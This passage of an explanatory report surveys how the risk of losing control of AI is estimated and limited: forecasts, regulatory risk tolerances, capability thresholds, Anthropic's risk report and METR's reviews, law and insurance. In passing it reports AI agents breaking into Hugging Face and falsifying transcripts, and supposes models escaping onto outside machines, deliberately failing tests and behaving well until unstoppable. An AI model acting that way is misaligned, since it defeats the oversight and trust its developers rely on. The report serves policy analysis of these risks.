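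Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for events that have never happened, gives very different estimates depending on the starting year. After *n* years without the event, it gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the event will happen in the next year. Counting from Turing's talk in 1951, there have been 75 years without a permanent loss of control, which gives 1.3% a year. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives about 17%. Both figures are nearly worthless, because the AI of 1951 or 2022 could hardly have escaped human control and those safe years are weak evidence about more capable systems.

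Physicists had a much better comparison when people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. According to Kent, one team used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the risk over the collider's ten-year life. The limits ranged from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion, depending on what the team assumed about the collisions.

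Those were upper limits rather than estimates, so the true risk could have been far lower or zero. Kent adds that the team did not say how confident anyone could be in the assumptions. The choice of assumptions changed the answer 500,000-fold even though the Moon provided billions of years of natural experiments, and there is no comparable evidence for AI.

### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

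*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey of judgements about AI risk. The survey took place in 2023 and drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those invited.

The results depended on the wording. When asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", respondents gave a median answer of 5%. Other respondents were asked for the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so its probability can't be higher, and at least some of these answers must have been rough impressions prompted by the question. Answers also varied widely among respondents. Depending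 on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers in a 2022 tournament. Participants wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The two groups disagreed almost as much after months of discussion as they had at the start.

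Both exercises took place before agents could break into another company's systems, so they are now mainly of historical interest. People have also been able to check the participants' judgement using the tournament's near-term questions. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025.

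Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

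This is a good reason to give less weight to low estimates of risk that depend on slow progress. It is a weaker reason to trust high estimates, because Todd's scoring covers only predictions of how quickly AI will do things like pass a mathematics test. Someone who is right about those can still be wrong about whether AI would turn on people.

The newest individual estimates are high and come from people who work on controlling AI. Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, puts the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at about 35% to 40%, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026). He thinks AI could fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031, produce four or five years of progress in one year, and lead to superintelligence by 2032 or 2033.

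In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's report of the remark, *'Sock puppets'* (2026), gives no percentage, so "high" could mean 10% to one listener and 60% to another. People who choose to work on AI safety are also more likely than others to have considered the danger serious before they started, so their opinions are not a representative sample of expert judgement.

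Prominent sceptics rarely give the risk as a percentage. *ASI existential risk* quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who calls discussion of the danger "premature" and says superintelligence "will be under our control". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, compares the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these numbers. They consider three ways to justify a forecast. A forecaster can use a reference class of similar past events or a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but they argue that AI has no good reference class and no such theory. TheRemaining option is personal judgement, which they compare to feelings dressed up as numbers. They argue that a government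 that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification, because those who disagree cannot check a forecaster's personal judgement.

They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none of them happens, the second forecaster looks better, but even if the first forecaster's estimates were right, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no disasters. It would take about 300 such questions, all without a disaster, for the first forecaster's figure to look clearly too high. Nobody has 300 comparable questions about AI, and there would be little opportunity to score the forecasts after a permanent loss of control.

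Supporters of estimating reply that every decision implies a probability anyway. The costs set a threshold, as they do for pausing an AI after an alarm. A $10 billion programme that would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is worth the money if that chance is above 0.2%. A government that cares only about expected costs and turns the programme down is acting as if the chance were lower. Supporters argue that leaving the number unstated would only make it harder to challenge.

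The reply is right, but the decision implies only that the probability is on one side of 0.2%. An official who believes it is between 1% and 50% can approve the programme without choosing a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as better cybersecurity. Precise numbers matter when a policy is so expensive that reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they do for a long halt to AI development. The estimates are also least useful in those cases, because choosing one largely decides the answer.

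Percentages are still useful, even if nobody should set policy by them alone. Having to give one forces people to state what they mean, which reveals where they disagree.

### Which inputs drive the estimates apart

Carlsmith's report drew written reviews from other researchers, including Soares and Thorstad, whose opposing views on shutdown resistance run through much of the debate. Their totals appear here alongside the other estimates:

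| Who, and when | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad, reviewing Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment because people cannot control AI | None | 10% |
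| Greenblatt, 2026 | Some form of AI takeover | 2040 | 35–40% |
| Soares, reviewing Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | More than 77% |
| Tegmark, 2025 | Existential threat from a highly advanced AI | None | 90% |

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Tegmark's figure assumes somebody builds the AI, whereas Greenblatt's allows for the chance that nobody does by 2040. A person who accepted Tegmark's 90% but saw only a 40% chance of such an AI being built by 2040 would put the risk by that date at 36%, which is within Greenblatt's range.

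Estimates also depend heavily on which outcome they cover. In 2023, Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, but a 46% chance that people would somehow irreversibly damage their future within ten years of building powerful AI. The second figure includes damage that occurs without an AI taking control.

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to understand one another. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm and how bad it would be.

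Soares and Thorstad judged the same six premises with the same deadline and still differed by a factor of nearly four million, so different questions can't explain the gap. Their main disagreements correspond to two of Carlsmith's premises: that developers will find it much harder to build AI that doesn't seek power, and that people will fail to stop AI that does. Carlsmith gave each 40%. His total would rise from 5% to 29% if both were 95%, and fall to 0.003% if both were 1%. These two inputs alone can change the answer by a factor of about 9,000, and both depend on how AI systems and their overseers would behave in situations that nobody has yet tested.

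## How limits on the risk are set

People can agree on a limit to a risk even if they disagree about its size. Nuclear and aviation regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of accident. AI companies mostly tie their safeguards to what a model can do, so they don't have to estimate the chance of a disaster. Some researchers also want insurers to price the risk, as they already do for terrorist attacks that have never happened.

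### Maximum probabilities in nuclear power and aviation

A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker is willing to accept. Regulators in other industries have published many of them:

| Regulator | Event | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Large, early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
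| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Death of a nearby resident soon after a reactor accident | About 1 in 2 million per year |
| US and European aviation regulators | Any one system failure that would probably destroy an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | An industrial accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year |

The aviation figure comes from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion hours.

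The Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its limit on the risks people already face. Under its 1986 safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit for the plant is about 5 in 10 million a year.

Neither method carries over easily to AI, which has no comparable accident record and a far larger worst case. The British limit for accidents that kill 50 people works out at 0.01 expected deaths a year. If an event could kill all 8 billion people, the same expected toll would allow it a yearly probability of

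0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 800 billion.

No calculation could show that an AI met this limit, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be much larger than the limit, as Ord and colleagues explained.

Even a far looser limit of one in a million a year would allow a total risk of only about 0.008% from 2022 to 2100. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction, 0.38%, is about 50 times that, though it is one of the lower published estimates. A government that adopted the limit would not need to decide whether the superforecasters or the more worried AI specialists were right, because the risk from AI would exceed the limit on either estimate. But people who think the benefits of AI justify a larger risk would reject the limit, and the argument would then be about how much risk to accept rather than how likely extinction is.

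Regulators would also have to divide the allowed risk among models. If the world accepted a one-in-a-million chance of disaster a year and companies were running 50 frontier models, each model's share would be only one in 50 million.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise. A company would first set a numerical limit on risk and use it to work out which model abilities call for safeguards. It would then base its decisions mainly on those abilities, because it can test them more reliably than it can estimate the risk.

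### Thresholds that need no probability

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The developer names an ability that would make serious harm possible, designs tests for it, and sets the threshold somewhat below the dangerous level. It also specifies in advance which safeguards a model that reaches the threshold must have.

Anthropic applied such a threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger filters meant to stop it from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these measures, but it could no longer rule this out. Stix and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's policy covers abilities that a model could use to "undermine human control".

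A company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them, as Anthropic did when it dropped self-replication from the triggers for stricter safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a broader complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned a promise. The company had promised to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, but it weakens a promise meant to bind the company when keeping it became difficult.

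Stix and colleagues think researchers do not yet understand well enough which abilities lead to loss of control. They would rather limit where an AI works, what tools it has, and what it may do with them, all of which people can decide directly. For example, a hospital could keep AI away from its power supply, whatever the AI's test scores. Such limits protect less against a system that gains access on its own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

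### Both methods applied to an escaping AI

Suppose a regulator limits the risk of AI escaping permanently onto outside machines to one in a million a year. In the earlier example of a probabilistic risk assessment, a company's agents put one copy a year onto such machines, and the risk of a permanent escape was about 1% a year, which is 10,000 times the limit.

To meet the limit through better removal alone, defenders would have to fail no more than once in a million attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million removals without a failure. The company could instead argue from theory, but then the regulator would have to trust the theory.

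To test a model against a capability threshold, a company would let it try to copy itself out of an isolated network defended by professionals. If the threshold were a 5% success rate, about 60 failures in a row would give 95% confidence that the model was below it. The company could run this test before every release.

The test is easier because it doesn't measure how much danger remains below 5%, or whether the safeguards are good enough for a model above it. A model that failed on purpose would also be judged safe. To set a tolerance, somebody has to consider the remaining danger, even if part of the answer is a guess. Koessler and colleagues' compromise makes sense because the company needs some view of acceptable risk to explain why the threshold is 5% and not 50%.

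### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Companies have begun to publish arguments about how much risk remains after their safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic builds its case on eight claims. Four of them carry much of the argument:

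- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did have such misalignment, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent or limit a catastrophe.

Since Anthropic has only moderate confidence in the last claim, its case depends heavily on the one before it. The company supports that claim with four arguments, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones, but none of the four justifies a conclusion stronger than "unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. If a model recognised when it was being tested, the evidence for more than one of these arguments might be misleading. Anthropic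 lists this among the limitations of its case, along with the possibility that abilities or behaviour change suddenly as models grow.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

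Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in its argument but could not independently check its evidence. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also gave limited capability as one reason for agreeing that the risk was low. This is a good reason while models remain limited, but it weakens as they become more capable. Unless safeguards and methods for detecting misalignment also improve, METR could reach a different conclusion about a later model without finding any new fault in it.

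In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so even a threshold defined without a probability of disaster can depend on a forecast.

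Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people are discussing audits before anyone has settled on methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own policy, but without an agreed way to measure the risk, it is much harder to check whether the policy keeps that risk low.

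### What Europe, California and the White House ask for

Current rules mostly let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to assess four risks from their most capable general-purpose models: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what their models can do, and they may add estimates of probability. They must then explain which tiers they consider acceptable and why, leaving a margin for error. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act, the law behind it, is binding.

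California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they test for them. The law covers, among other catastrophes, a single incident in which a model evades its developer's or user's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

Loss of control is also among the "critical safety incidents" that developers have to report, usually within 15 days, but only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but some agents falsified their transcripts, so it might have counted under another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. For that clause to apply, the deception must also have materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The law does not let officials order a shutdown, which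 the AI Kill Switch Act would allow.

A US Senate bill comes closest to requiring a probability estimate. According to Stix and colleagues, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are.

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments instead. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December, the companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each has to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for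 those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents accessed systems in this way in July. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. None of the dated commitments sets a maximum risk or specifies an ability that would trigger safeguards, so how useful the auditors are will depend largely on the standards due in January.

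### Why insurers withdraw

An insurer has a direct interest in estimating risk correctly, because it loses money when it is wrong. To set a premium, it multiplies the chance of a claim by the likely size of the claim, then adds its costs and a margin. If the yearly chance of a $10 million claim could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the expected yearly cost is between $10,000 and $500,000. An insurer that charges near the bottom of this range may go bankrupt, and one that charges near the top will attract mainly the riskiest customers. When the range is this wide, refusing to cover the risk is often sensible.

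*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Generative AI fails three of the nine conditions on a standard list for an insurable risk outright. Nobody knows the largest possible loss or how often losses will happen, and insurers can't see which models their customers use or how well they control them.

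Shared models add to the problem. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will hardly ever pay more than $250 million. If all the customers rely on one model and a single fault would make them all claim at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year.

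Most of the claims that worry insurers today are ordinary lawsuits, such as those over copyright. Insurers' withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about the probability of losing control of AI. It does show that insurers lack the data to price even the more familiar harms.

### Pricing attacks that have never happened

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers had a similar problem with terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that shares very large losses between insurers and the government. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums must cover the first $200 million of its losses from an attack. If it loses $700 million, the government pays 80% of the remaining $500 million. In many cases, the Treasury must later recover its money through surcharges on premiums.

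Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want to copy one part of this programme for AI, an annual exercise called the data call:

1. The Treasury's insurance office writes a detailed scenario of an attack.
2. Insurers work out what they would have to pay on the policies they have actually sold.
3. They divide the total into what falls within their deductible, what they would pay above it, and what the government would pay.
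4. An outside organisation combines the answers and passes them to the Treasury without naming the insurers.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane loaded with fuel into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury gives the exact coordinates of the crash and assumes that cloud service returns within 168 hours. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. Losses in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, were estimated at more than $240 billion. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

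An AI version could describe agents that spread through cloud companies and include estimates of the losses if people stopped them after 12 hours, two days or a week. These estimates would show how much the damage grows when stopping the agents takes longer, which is one of the most important unknowns in estimating the risk. They would also show which customers, such as hospitals, account for most of the loss, so governments could protect them first.

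The exercise would estimate the cost of an attack if one happened, but not the probability of an attack, which an insurer also needs to set a premium. Carpenter and colleagues still think underwriters' discipline would draw attention away from the least plausible catastrophes. They may be right about exaggerated damage figures, but this discipline would do less to correct exaggerated probabilities.

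Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty. AI disasters could be global and could set off one another, so a useful exercise might have to be far larger than the one for terrorism. They reply that many AI disasters would do kinds of damage insurers already know, such as a long cloud failure, and that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001. The comparison with terrorism is encouraging for losses of billions of dollars, but under the terrorism programme the government pays no more once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year.

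### Losses that no insurer could pay

If people permanently lost control of AI, no working insurer would be left to pay the claim, and perhaps nobody would be left to receive it. Premiums would also reflect almost none of the danger. Suppose an AI company has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a loss of $550 trillion, the top of the scale that Stix and colleagues used. The expected harm is $550 billion a year. If the company is worth $1 trillion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion a year. CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance covers at most roughly $300 million. An insurer with that limit would expect to pay only $300,000 a year for this risk and would have little reason to charge more.

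CSIS proposes that the government cover catastrophic AI losses above what the private market can bear, as it does for terrorism. This could keep insurance available after a very large disaster, but it would not help after an irreversible one. It could also make companies less careful, unless they had to pay for the coverage and meet safety conditions.

Insurance could still reduce the risk of smaller failures. Suppose a company has a 2% yearly chance of a $50 million incident, and regular shutdown drills would cut this to 0.5%. The expected yearly loss would fall from $1 million to $250,000, so an insurer could take up to $750,000 off the yearly premium of a company that runs the drills. Fire insurers have influenced construction in this way for over a century. According to CSIS, in 1896 they founded the association that writes many American fire codes, and they still charge according to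 how strictly each community enforces such codes. To do the same for AI, insurers would need to know what happens inside the companies, so CSIS also recommends a national incident database and licensed organisations to verify safety claims.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that companies that cause small accidents should also pay for the risk of a larger one. A court would add punitive damages if the conduct that caused the accident might have caused one too large for the company to pay for. If one in 10,000 accidents of a certain kind would grow from $10 million of damage to $1 trillion, the court would add $100 million to the damages for each accident. Somebody would still have to estimate the one in 10,000, but they could work from the records of a real accident.

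Drills, monitoring and quick shutdown can prevent small failures and keep some from becoming large, so lower insurance premiums for developers that use these measures could also reduce the risk of losing control. Such premiums would do much less about an AI that behaved well until nobody could stop it, because it would cause no early accidents for insurers to price or courts to punish.
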